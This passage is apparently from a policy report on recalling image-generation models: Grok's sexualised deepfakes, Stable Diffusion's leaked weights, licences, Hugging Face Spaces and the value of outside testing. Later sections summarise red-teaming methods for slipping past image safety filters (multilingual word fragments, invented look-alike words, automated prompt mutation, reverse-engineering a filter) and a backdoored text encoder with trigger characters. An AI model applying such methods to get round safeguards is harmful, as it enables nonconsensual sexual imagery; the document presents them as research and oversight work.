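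The problem continued into June, when International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered a WIRED investigation. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that users had learned to get past the limits with veiled descriptions, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the limits worked.

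xAI had also made the job harder for itself. It had introduced a "Spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025. A service that bans all sexual pictures needs only to recognise them, whereas Grok's safeguards also had to distinguish an invented person from a real one.

#### What regulators could do

Governments applied pressure quickly, but formal investigations have been slow. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported on 22 January that several countries had banned Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X imposed the stricter limits. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that outside pressure contributed to X's decision.

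Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but in February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at that point, with no finding against X. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for a breach.

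The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports did not mention Grok as a risk. X seems to have done very little of the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues put at the start of their scheme. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

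The EU has since added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children or of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers companies that put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. This makes safeguards a condition of selling the system, so the public depends less on a company's willingness to withdraw it later. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce existing ones.

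Victims and governments have also gone to court. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, in November 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about safety. The states also claim that the company deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users, but the courts have yet to test that claim.

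#### Why Google acted faster than X

Google and X were both technically able to stop the pictures within hours. Google stopped generating all pictures of people within days of a public outcry over historical inaccuracies. X took two weeks to block a much more serious abuse, and the block covered only part of the service.

The companies' interests probably explain much of the difference. Inaccurate pictures embarrassed Google, so a pause helped its reputation. The surge brought X attention. Its head of product announced on 6 January that X had just seen the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the pictures. Harrison Dupré writes that Musk at first laughed at the altered images and praised the growth in users. O'Brien and colleagues had identified harm to the company as one thing that discourages corrections, and X stood to lose traffic by acting.

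Two cases cannot establish a rule, but Grok is strong evidence that hosted access is not a safeguard in itself. The power to recall a model protects people only if the developer watches for harm and is willing to give something up to stop it. Regulators and courts can push a reluctant developer to act, but they usually do so late.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, pointed out that tools for undressing people in photographs already existed but had never been as easy to use as Grok or reached as many people. X's response was slow and partial, but restricting Grok's public account took away much of that reach for every user at once. Nobody could have done this with a model that people had already downloaded.

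### The retirement of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

OpenAI has withdrawn DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 altogether, but safety does not seem to have been the reason. In March 2025 it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's image generation, which follows detailed instructions better and can edit uploaded pictures. It later removed both models from its API, but first gave programmers months to switch to newer ones, a delay that would be unlikely if it had thought the models were dangerous.

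The replacements can also produce more deceptive images. OpenAI warned in the card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI's newer filters may well make the service safer overall, but that benefit comes from the replacement and does not show why OpenAI retired the old models.

Retiring a model does hinder outside testers. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, version 2.5 in September and version 2.6 in November, so a study of one version may be out of date by publication. Now that OpenAI has removed DALL-E 2 from its service, outsiders can no longer send it the red team's prompts about prisoners and angry men to check how often it drew men of colour.

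## Why published weights cannot be called back

Stability AI also planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages. It first ran the model on its own servers for invited testers. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 of them were making 1.7 million pictures a day by the time the company began sharing the weights with researchers. During the hosted test, Stability AI could have changed or withdrawn the model, as OpenAI could with DALL-E 2. It lost that power once researchers had the weights, before the public release.

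### Two leaks

On 10 August 2022, Kirn reported in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* that Stability AI had opened Stable Diffusion to academic researchers. Just over a thousand researchers had access within about a week, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Somebody then posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users made pornographic pictures of celebrities with it. ETCentric noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

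Sources seem to disagree about when the weights leaked. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives 17 August, relying on a single TechCrunch article. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release but doesn't date that release. Counting from 10 August gives 22 August, but Stability AI published the weights for everyone that day, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), so it would hardly count as a leak.

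The dates are consistent if Solaiman counted from the start of the hosted test, which was already running on 10 August. A leak on 17 August would mean the test began on 5 August. The most likely order is therefore hosted testing in early August, weights for researchers on 10 August, the leak by 17 August and the public release on 22 August.

The leak gave abusers a head start of only about five days, so it probably added little to the harm that followed. But it meant that Stability AI had lost the power to recall the weights before their public release. If a tester had found something alarming on 18 August, the company could have cancelled that release but not retrieved the copy on 4chan.

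A leak was always likely with so many recipients. Suppose that each of 1,000 researchers had a one in 1,000 chance of passing on the weights, and that they acted independently. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With 50 researchers, it would be about 5%. A developer that wants to share weights and still be able to stop the release therefore has to keep the group small, which limits how much testing the group can do.

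In June 2023, Stability AI offered researchers the weights of a larger model, SDXL 0.9, under a research-only licence. Within weeks, copies were again circulating online, and the company published version 1.0 in late July.

In the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, researchers had the weights for only 12 days before the public did, whereas OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said that the company had used data from its hosted test and worked with legal and ethics staff at Hugging Face. Solaiman writes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Twelve days is very little time to study how a model depicts people, though it may be enough to write a licence and attach a filter.

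### What happens when a developer tries

A developer that finds a serious flaw in a published model can delete the files from its own page, which stops new downloads from that page, but everyone who has already downloaded the model still has a complete copy. The public version of Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it ran on a good home computer. It worked without contacting Stability AI, so the company could not disable it remotely and had no reliable list of who was using it.

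Anyone with a copy of the weights can also upload it elsewhere. Website operators willing to help remove copies can look for exact duplicates by computing each file's fingerprint, a short code that depends on the file's contents. But even a trivial change to the file changes the fingerprint, and the copy may be on a website whose operator won't help, or on a file-sharing network with no central operator.

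Many of the copies have been modified. People fine-tune a model and publish the result under a new name, or average the weights of several models into one. They also share small add-on files that teach a model a particular face or drawing style. These files, often called LoRAs after the training technique, contain only the adjustments and need the original model to run. Deleting the developer's page doesn't remove these modified models or add-on files, and a LoRA still works with any copy of the original its user has.

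The developer might publish a repaired version instead. If the model were hosted, this would fix the flaw for everyone, but people who downloaded the weights can keep running the old version. Those who exploit the flaw are often the least willing to switch. An artist may upgrade because the new version draws hands more accurately, but somebody who makes sexual pictures of classmates has good reason to keep the old one.

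The safety filter doesn't help either, since it runs on the user's own machine. Stability AI turned its filter on by default, but even the official software let users adjust the settings.

Permanence also benefits honest users. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argue for responsible open release, partly because the owners of closed models can change or remove them without warning. A company that has built a product on such a model then has to rebuild the product. Nobody can take away weights that the company has downloaded, but a developer can't give honest users this security without giving it to abusers as well.

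### The attempts to withdraw version 1.5

Version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion shows how all this works in practice, because several organisations have tried to withdraw it or asked others to.

Stability AI paid for the computing power used to train Stable Diffusion, but the model grew out of work by researchers at the start-up Runway and at LMU Munich. In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face while Stability AI was still holding it back. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, replied publicly that Runway had helped create the model and was entitled to publish it. Stability AI soon dropped the request, and the model stayed up.

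The request concerned ownership, but safety was part of the background. Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, wrote at the time that the company was taking longer over version 1.5 because regulators and the public had urged it to do more against illegal and harmful uses. One developer had delayed release for safety reasons, and another developer of the same model published it anyway. When several organisations have the weights and a plausible right to publish them, the least cautious one decides for all of them. Discussions of release usually assume that a single developer makes the decision.

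In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an investigation of LAION-5B, the public collection of picture links and captions from which the Stable Diffusion team had drawn its training data. Thiel compared fingerprints of the linked pictures with those of known child abuse images, so that nobody had to look at the pictures themselves. He found more than 3,200 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000.

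Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 "where feasible", unless somebody had added safety measures. He considered version 1.5 the most popular model for making explicit pictures. Finding abuse images in the training data did not prove that they were the main reason the model could depict abuse. Thiel pointed out that a model can also combine what it has learned from adult pornography with what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children. But the victims had an obvious interest in keeping pictures of their abuse out of a product's training data, whatever the effect on its output.

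LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups. This corrected the dataset for anyone who trained a model on it afterwards, but it did not change models that developers had already trained. Removing the influence of particular pictures from trained weights is much harder than deleting links from a list, and a great many people had copies of these weights on their computers.

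Version 1.5 remained on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months, until Runway deleted all its models there in late August 2024. Runway gave no reason, so nobody outside the company can say whether it was responding to Thiel. The deletion broke software that fetched the model from Runway's page. Another Hugging Face account soon offered a copy, labelled as a mirror of the deleted model, and people switched their software to it.

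This was close to the best case for a recall, because the publisher itself deleted the files from the best-known website for sharing models, after a respected institution had given a very strong reason. The deletion still caused users little more than a brief inconvenience. The mirror served both researchers who needed the old model to repeat their experiments and anyone who wanted it for abuse, and a file host has no way to let in only the researchers.

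Stability AI filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. This made the new version less useful for making pornography, which gave people who wanted to make it a reason to keep using version 1.5.

### Terms of use

Since developers can't retrieve the weights, they have tried to control what people do with them. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. Unlike an ordinary open-source licence, it forbids certain uses, including exploiting children, harassing people and spreading false information to harm someone. Anyone who passes on the model or a fine-tuned version of it has to pass on these restrictions, and a company that offers the model as a service has to show them to its customers.

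The licence contains a recall clause. The licensor reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model" when somebody breaks the terms, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Read literally, this gives Stability AI much the same power over Stable Diffusion that OpenAI has over DALL-E. But the software contains no mechanism for exercising this legal right, so the company has no technical means of restricting a copy on somebody's own computer.

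The licence is more useful against an identifiable company than against an anonymous user. If an app maker advertised Stable Diffusion as a way to undress people, the licensor could sue, or could cite the breach when asking an app store to remove the app. To act against an anonymous user, the licensor would first have to discover the breach and then identify the person responsible. The victim, who has the strongest reason to act, is not a party to the licence.

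People who build on these models have resisted stricter licence terms. In June 2024, Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models, temporarily banned everything based on the new Stable Diffusion 3 because its staff worried that the licence gave Stability AI too much power over models derived from it. The following month, Stability AI rewrote the licence and promised not to ask anyone to delete derived models unless they broke the law or its terms. Few people want to spend months improving a model if its developer might later make them delete their work. A developer that wants others to build on its models therefore has a commercial reason to give up even a legal power of recall.

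### Holding back one ability

A developer can also publish a model without some of its abilities. Meta tried this in June 2024 with Chameleon, which could take in and produce both text and pictures. Meta gave researchers a version that could take in both but produce only text. It said it was not releasing the image generation model at that time because risks remained.

Removing an ability before release is in principle sounder than attaching a filter, because users cannot turn on an ability the model lacks. But Meta only restricted Chameleon's ability to make pictures in the released version, and did not erase everything the model had learned in training. By July, an academic team had published Anole, a version of Chameleon that could make pictures again after a small amount of further training.

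The team's motives were scientific, and there is no sign that anyone used Anole to do harm. Other image generators were freely available at the time, and some were better. The case shows that the developer and the recipients may disagree about what a release contains. Meta was releasing a text generator that understood pictures, but the academics received most of an image generator. An ability that the model never learned is harder to add, because the user has to supply the missing pictures and the computing power to train on them. For one person's face, though, very few pictures and very little computing power turned out to be enough.

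### What the hosts can remove

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular real people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Most of the models were fine-tuned versions of, or add-ons for, two open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux.

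Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* explains in a summary that the researchers worked from the models' names, descriptions and tags. They found that 96% of the models targeted women, and that many were labelled in ways that showed an intention to make sexual pictures without consent, which the websites' rules forbade. Labels are fairly good evidence of what a model is for, but they do not show how people used it. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since one person can download a file several times and then make thousands of pictures or none.

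Removing open weights from websites like Civitai is the closest thing to recalling them. Most people find models by searching a well-known site, so removing a model from that site deters all but determined users. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. These companies had no part in developing the models, but their pressure did more to restrict them than the licence had.

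404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That would be about one in seven of the almost 35,000 models in the Oxford count, though the comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and 404 Media looked at only one of the places where the models might have gone. Even so, it suggests that the ban made many of these models harder to find, and that one website's ban works much better if other websites ban them too.

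Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but it has enforced this rule unevenly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there with file names that openly described pornographic pictures of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the models that Transformer reported and left others up.

#### The test of Hugging Face's image editors

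Hugging Face also runs models online, so people can use them without downloading anything. Its "Spaces" are small web apps that users build around a model and that anyone can try in a browser. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. It gave each one a plain six-word request to undress a woman in a picture. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine models complied. The researchers used no tricks and did not reword the request.

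Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse requests to undress people. The comparison is fair for Spaces, because a user of a Space never sees the weights and could not switch off a filter its author had built in.

Few authors had built in a safeguard. In the full report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe collecting the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and having a language model read the code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these checked the finished result, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method would miss a safeguard inside the model, but the undressing test suggests that such safeguards were rare too.

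Bouchaud and Semenzin also studied what people ask for by setting up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 73% (roughly 790) were sexual. Of these, 83% asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people, so the usual target was not a celebrity.

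Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound for Spaces like theirs, because they had not advertised their own as sexual. The true figure could also be lower. New Spaces may attract an unusually large share of sexual requests, because somebody whom ChatGPT has just refused has a reason to try an unknown tool, while a person who wants to remove the background from a photograph can use many well-known ones. Bouchaud and Semenzin also could not tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real. But even if the share on popular Spaces were much smaller, the experiment shows that people go to ordinary image-editing tools for this purpose, and nearly all of those tools let them try.

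Two days after the report came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on behalf of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, where she is the senior Democrat. Her letter cites WIRED's account of the company's reply. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

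This defence has some merit, because each Space runs its author's code, so prompts and pictures don't all pass through one point in a standard form, as they do at OpenAI. But Hugging Face could test a Space before promoting it. A week after the letter, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce such pictures, and said it had worked on Hugging Face's own site. Such testing could achieve much the same end as filtering every request, though it doesn't refute the company's claim about that filtering.

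Deciding what to do with the results is harder. If the nine models are typical, a check like this would flag most of the popular image editors, which people also use to restore old photographs. Hugging Face would have to remove them or make their authors add filters. Requiring filters seems reasonable, since the main drawbacks are the extra work for authors and some wrongly blocked pictures. But filters would protect only people whose abusers use the website, because the same models could still be downloaded without them.

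### What the law requires of publishers and hosts

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the pictures and on tools that make them, and have said much less about weights.

| Law | What it requires | Does it cover weights? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Take It Down Act | Nobody may publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request | No | Criminal ban since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
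| EU: ban added to the AI Act | Nobody may market AI systems designed to make sexual images of children or of people without consent, or systems without reasonable safeguards against this | Tools, yes; weights alone, unclear | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| EU: directive on violence against women (2024) | Member states must make it a crime to produce fake sexually explicit pictures of people and share them publicly without consent | No | Adopted; member states have until June 2027 to comply |
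| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Nobody may create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or ask someone else to | No | In force since February 2026 |

The Take It Down Act helps a victim get a picture removed from a social network, but it gives her no way to demand that a website remove a model trained on her face. She can report each picture as it appears, but whoever has the model can make another in seconds.

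The British offence reaches further into private use than the American one, because it covers making a picture as well as publishing it. The UK government has also targeted the tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a recall, because the state cannot retrieve the copies but can give everyone who holds one a strong reason to delete it. However, the offence applies only to models made or adapted for that purpose, which excludes a general model like Stable Diffusion. WIRED reported in July 2026 that Britain also planned to ban apps that digitally undress people by the end of the year.

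American states have tried broader bans, which carry risks. Minnesota's law against nudification, which Elon Musk is fighting in court, counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies whether or not the person in the picture objected. In *nudification*, the Techdirt bloggers Masnick and Moody criticize the law on both grounds but accept that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping abuse. In September 2026 a judge ruled against Musk's side, citing its delay of almost three months before suing. The ruling did not settle whether the law violates the right to free speech.

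The EU's ban matters most for the websites that host open models. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from its ban on prohibited practices, so a publisher cannot avoid the ban by giving its tool away. However, under the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as an interface. A Space that undresses people in a browser looks like a system. A file of weights on the same website may not be one, although anyone with modest skills can turn it into one in an afternoon.

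It is also unclear who would be responsible for a Space. Its author wrote the code, another company may have trained the model, and Hugging Face supplies the computers and the audience. Hassan asked the company to explain how these parties share responsibility for preventing misuse. In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

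Regulators will also have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard for a model that people can download. If a filter that users can switch off is enough, the ban will change little for open weights. If the safeguard has to withstand someone trying to remove it, hardly any current open-weight image model would qualify, and developers would have to leave the European market or keep their weights private.

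## What large numbers of outside testers find

Bird and colleagues weigh the power to recall a model against the benefit of mass stress testing. Such testing involves two separate things: more testers, and deeper access for each of them to the weights, the code or the training data.

More than 1.5 million people used DALL-E 2 through its website, without access to the weights. A developer loses the power to recall a model only when it releases the weights, so the case for open release depends mostly on what testers can find with the weights that they couldn't find through a website.

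### Why numbers matter

Suppose that a flaw appears on average once in every N pictures, and that each picture is independent of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in n pictures is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

Take a flaw that appears once in 100,000 pictures. OpenAI's first outside red team for DALL-E 2 had 23 members. If each had made 200 pictures (an invented number), the team would have made 4,600, and its chance of seeing the flaw would have been

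1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%.

By September 2022, DALL-E 2's users were making more than two million pictures a day. At that rate, a flaw that appears once in 100,000 pictures would have turned up about 20 times a day. Testers would need to make about 300,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That would take 1,500 people making 200 pictures each, while DALL-E 2's users made 300,000 in under four hours.

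The formula overstates a large crowd's chance of finding a flaw, because people tend to try similar things. Suppose the flaw affects one in 100 pictures of weddings in a particular country and no other pictures, and that one prompt in 1,000 asks for such a wedding. Overall, the flaw still appears once in 100,000 pictures. But one tester who knows those weddings and makes 200 pictures of them has an 87% chance of seeing it. If nobody tries them, the chance is zero, however many other pictures people make.

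Someone can also hide a flaw deliberately. Bird and colleagues describe how Struppek and colleagues trained a "poisoned" text encoder that made the model produce unwanted pictures when a prompt contained certain trigger characters. A crowd typing ordinary prompts could make millions of pictures without triggering the flaw. A tester who had the files could at least compare the encoder with the original and see that somebody had altered it.

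A user who sees a flaw may not recognise it or bother to report it. If one in 100 people who saw the flaw in DALL-E 2 reported it, 20 appearances a day would produce one report every five days. Users could report flaws in OpenAI's Discord community, where the company counted more than 100,000 people sharing pictures and feedback in September 2022, or about one user in 15.

A hosted service also gives the developer a record of what users request. OpenAI could search 100,000 requests from the DALL-E 3 trial for public figures, including requests that no user had complained about. Bird and colleagues cite a figure of ten million daily users for Stable Diffusion, several times as many as DALL-E 2 had, but Stability AI could not see what people made on their own computers. The developer may therefore learn less from an open release even if more people test the model, unless users publish what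 they find.

### Why it matters who the testers are

For mass stress testing, Bird and colleagues cite Hutchinson and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about underspecification, the fact that any written description leaves out most of what a picture has to show. A prompt for a woman eating breakfast beside her pet does not give her age, the food or the kind of animal, but the model has to draw all three. It tends to fill the gaps with details that appeared together in its training data, so a prompt for a boss addressing workers is likely to produce a male boss.

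Some problems are visible only to someone who looks at the prompt and the picture together. A portrait of a black woman is harmless, and so is the prompt "an angry person", but a model that produces that portrait from that prompt repeats a racist stereotype. A filter that checks prompts and pictures separately would pass both.

Other problems take particular knowledge to notice. Testers may not know, for example, that some Indigenous Australian communities have taboos about pictures of people who have recently died. If a model is asked for a non-venomous Australian spider and draws a venomous one, the picture could endanger somebody who trusts it, but most testers wouldn't recognize the mistake.

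Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways for a model to handle a vague prompt. It can make the picture equally vague, for instance by drawing a stick figure or showing a person from behind. Or it can produce a set of pictures that covers the possible meanings, so a request for a boss returns pictures of a variety of people.

They give stress testing a single sentence, after their advice to adopt clear principles about what a system should and shouldn't do. Without such principles, testers cannot say whether four male bosses in a row count as a flaw.

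The paper argues a position and reports no experiment on testing. It gives a good reason to want testers from many cultures, but no evidence that a bigger crowd finds more. On its reasoning, 20 people from 20 countries might notice more than 2,000 from one. Hutchinson and colleagues also acknowledge that they had lived in only four countries between them, Australia, India, the UK and the US.

### Audits of bias

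One picture of a male boss is weak evidence of bias, because many bosses are men. Researchers therefore generate many pictures from the same prompt and count what they get.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion make 100 pictures for each of several occupations and compared the results with official US employment figures. The model exaggerated existing demographic differences. If none of 100 pictures of software developers shows a woman, for example, the model probably depicts women less than 3% of the time, far below their share of the profession.

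Outside researchers found stereotypes in response to ordinary prompts, including ones that mentioned only a character trait or an object. Asking explicitly for the opposite of a stereotype did not reliably remove it. They also found racist and ableist stereotypes in images from DALL-E 2, even though OpenAI had added safeguards against bias. Someone who wanted a picture for a presentation could run into any of these stereotypes but might not notice the pattern, which is clear in 100 pictures but hard to see in the handful a user gets.

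In *DALL-Eval*, first published in 2022, Cho, Zala and Bansal tested both what models could draw and how biased they were. They asked the models for simple scenes with a certain object, a certain number of objects, or one object beside another, and used software to check the pictures. The models were much better at drawing the right object than at getting the number or position right. To make the test fair, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on similar scenes, which they could do because they had the weights.

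Researchers tested models for bias with prompts such as "a photo of a nurse", and used software to estimate the gender and skin tone of the people in the resulting images. They found that the models associated certain occupations and objects with a particular gender or skin tone. Bird and colleagues summarise this as a finding about DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, but the DALL-E models in the study were public imitations. OpenAI had not published the weights of its own models.

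In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues studied how image models depict about 150 occupations. To avoid guessing the gender or ethnicity of fictional people, they first generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and grouped these portraits by visual similarity. They then generated portraits for each occupation and checked which groups they most resembled. The study used more than 96,000 pictures from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

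All three models drew too many people who resembled the white and male groups, and DALL-E 2's pictures were the least varied. MIT Technology Review reported that DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". OpenAI's model, the most cautiously released of the three, thus did worst on this measure. Months of staged access had clearly not removed the bias, but the models had different training data, so the result does not mean that caution made it worse.

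Ungless, Ross and Lauscher studied how text-to-image models depict non-cisgender people, whom larger audits had mostly ignored. For *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), they gave three models prompts that described someone either as cisgender or with a term for another gender identity, such as "transgender". The models consistently depicted people with some non-cisgender identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexual.

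The researchers also surveyed and interviewed people with these identities. Most participants rejected simple fixes, such as blocking any prompt that might produce offensive images. They preferred better training data, a role for their communities and the ability to adjust the results. A developer who saw only the pictures might have blocked the words for these identities, which would have stopped the offensive pictures by preventing any depiction of these people.

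### Finding copies of training pictures

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues measured how often models copy their training images. The paper is the clearest demonstration of what testers can gain from deeper access.

Researchers picked out the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's public training data. Using each picture's caption as the prompt, they generated 500 pictures, 175 million in all. The same prompt normally gives a different picture each time. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised a training picture, so the researchers compared the results with the original.

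They found 109 near-copies, some of them photographs of identifiable people. This was about one for every 3,200 captions they tried, and they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Bird and colleagues write that models such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion "often" replicate content, which overstates this result. Rare copying can still do serious harm if the picture is a private medical photograph. About 35% of the copied pictures carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

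Some of the researchers worked at Google, so they could also test Imagen. They tried 500 unusual pictures from its training data and recovered three, each of which had appeared there only once. The same method recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion, so Imagen was more prone to copying on this test. Google had withheld Imagen, which prevented outsiders from discovering this but also from extracting the pictures.

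The researchers needed only Stable Diffusion's output to find the copies, but they needed its training data to choose the captions and confirm the matches. In principle, a developer could publish the data and host the model, but the cost of generating the pictures would be a serious obstacle. At the price OpenAI announced for DALL-E 2 in July 2022, about $15 for 460 pictures, 175 million pictures would have cost roughly $5.7 million. The pictures in *Stable Bias* would have cost about $3,100.

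### Finding gaps in filters

Stability AI published the code for Stable Diffusion's safety filter in 2022 without documenting what the filter was meant to block. Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter to find out, and showed that its design had left gaps. If the filter had run only on a company's servers, they could have found some gaps by trial and error, but understanding why the gaps existed would have been much harder.

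Other researchers have got past filters with prompts alone. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes two tricks that Millière found. One combines pieces of words from different languages, and the other uses invented words that resemble real ones. A model may respond to enough of the pieces to draw the forbidden thing, while a filter that looks for whole words finds no match. Yang and colleagues automated the search by changing parts of a prompt until it passed the filter. Their method worked on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

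Automated testing can make many attempts without many people, but it needs a way to recognise which attempts succeed. A program can check whether a picture contains nudity more easily than whether it insults somebody's religion. Quaye and colleagues warn that automated methods miss the subtler harms.

Qu and colleagues collected real people's prompts from 4chan and from Lexica, a website where people share AI pictures, and ran them through four models. They judged about one picture in seven unsafe. Even safe prompts sometimes produced unsafe pictures. The rate for ordinary users was probably much lower, because the researchers had chosen prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures.

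The next table compares the access that researchers had with the access they needed.

| Study | What the researchers had | Would a hosted service have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion's weights; DALL-E 2 as a hosted service | Yes |
| Cho and colleagues | Weights | For bias, yes; for drawing skills, only if it allowed fine-tuning |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Two versions' weights; DALL-E 2 as a hosted service | Yes |
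| Ungless and colleagues | Both hosted and downloadable models | Yes |
| Carlini and colleagues | Stable Diffusion's weights and training data; Imagen from inside Google | Only with the training data and a very large budget |
| Rando and colleagues | The filter's code and weights | Only for finding some of the gaps |

Most of the bias audits could therefore have used hosted models, as long as the companies tolerated the audits and kept the models available. OpenAI has retired DALL-E 2, for instance, so nobody outside the company can repeat that model's part of *Stable Bias*.

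### A contest to find harmful pictures

Users make huge numbers of pictures, but few users look for flaws. Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest that began in 2023, recruited people to look for them. According to its proposal, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), red teams usually consist of a limited number of crowdworkers or experts employed by AI companies. The contest let anyone take part and published the results.

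Participants had to find prompts that seemed safe but produced harmful pictures. OpenAI had found this problem in its early tests of DALL-E 2 and gave the example of a model that draws real guns when asked for toys. It had acknowledged that its testing of such cases was limited and that they needed much more red-teaming.

The contest worked in three steps:

1. A participant typed a prompt, and the website showed up to 12 pictures from five models: DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. It did not reveal which model had made which picture, so a participant's opinion of a company could not affect the choice.
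2. The participant could reword the prompt and try again. On finding a harmful picture, the participant selected it.
3. The participant explained the trick, described what the picture really showed, and recorded the type of harm and any group it targeted.

The website saved every attempt, including those that nobody submitted. Five professional raters from a pool of 14 then checked each submission. To check the raters, the organisers mixed in examples with known answers. On average, the raters gave the expected answer for 92% of pictures but only 82% of prompts, so people found it harder to agree on whether prompts were safe.

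The first round ran from July to October 2023. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something. The round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, and people described about 1,500 of them in detail. A year earlier, DALL-E 2's users had been making 10,000 pictures every seven minutes, so the contest added very little to the number of pictures. It was valuable because people looked closely at the pictures and explained what was wrong with them.

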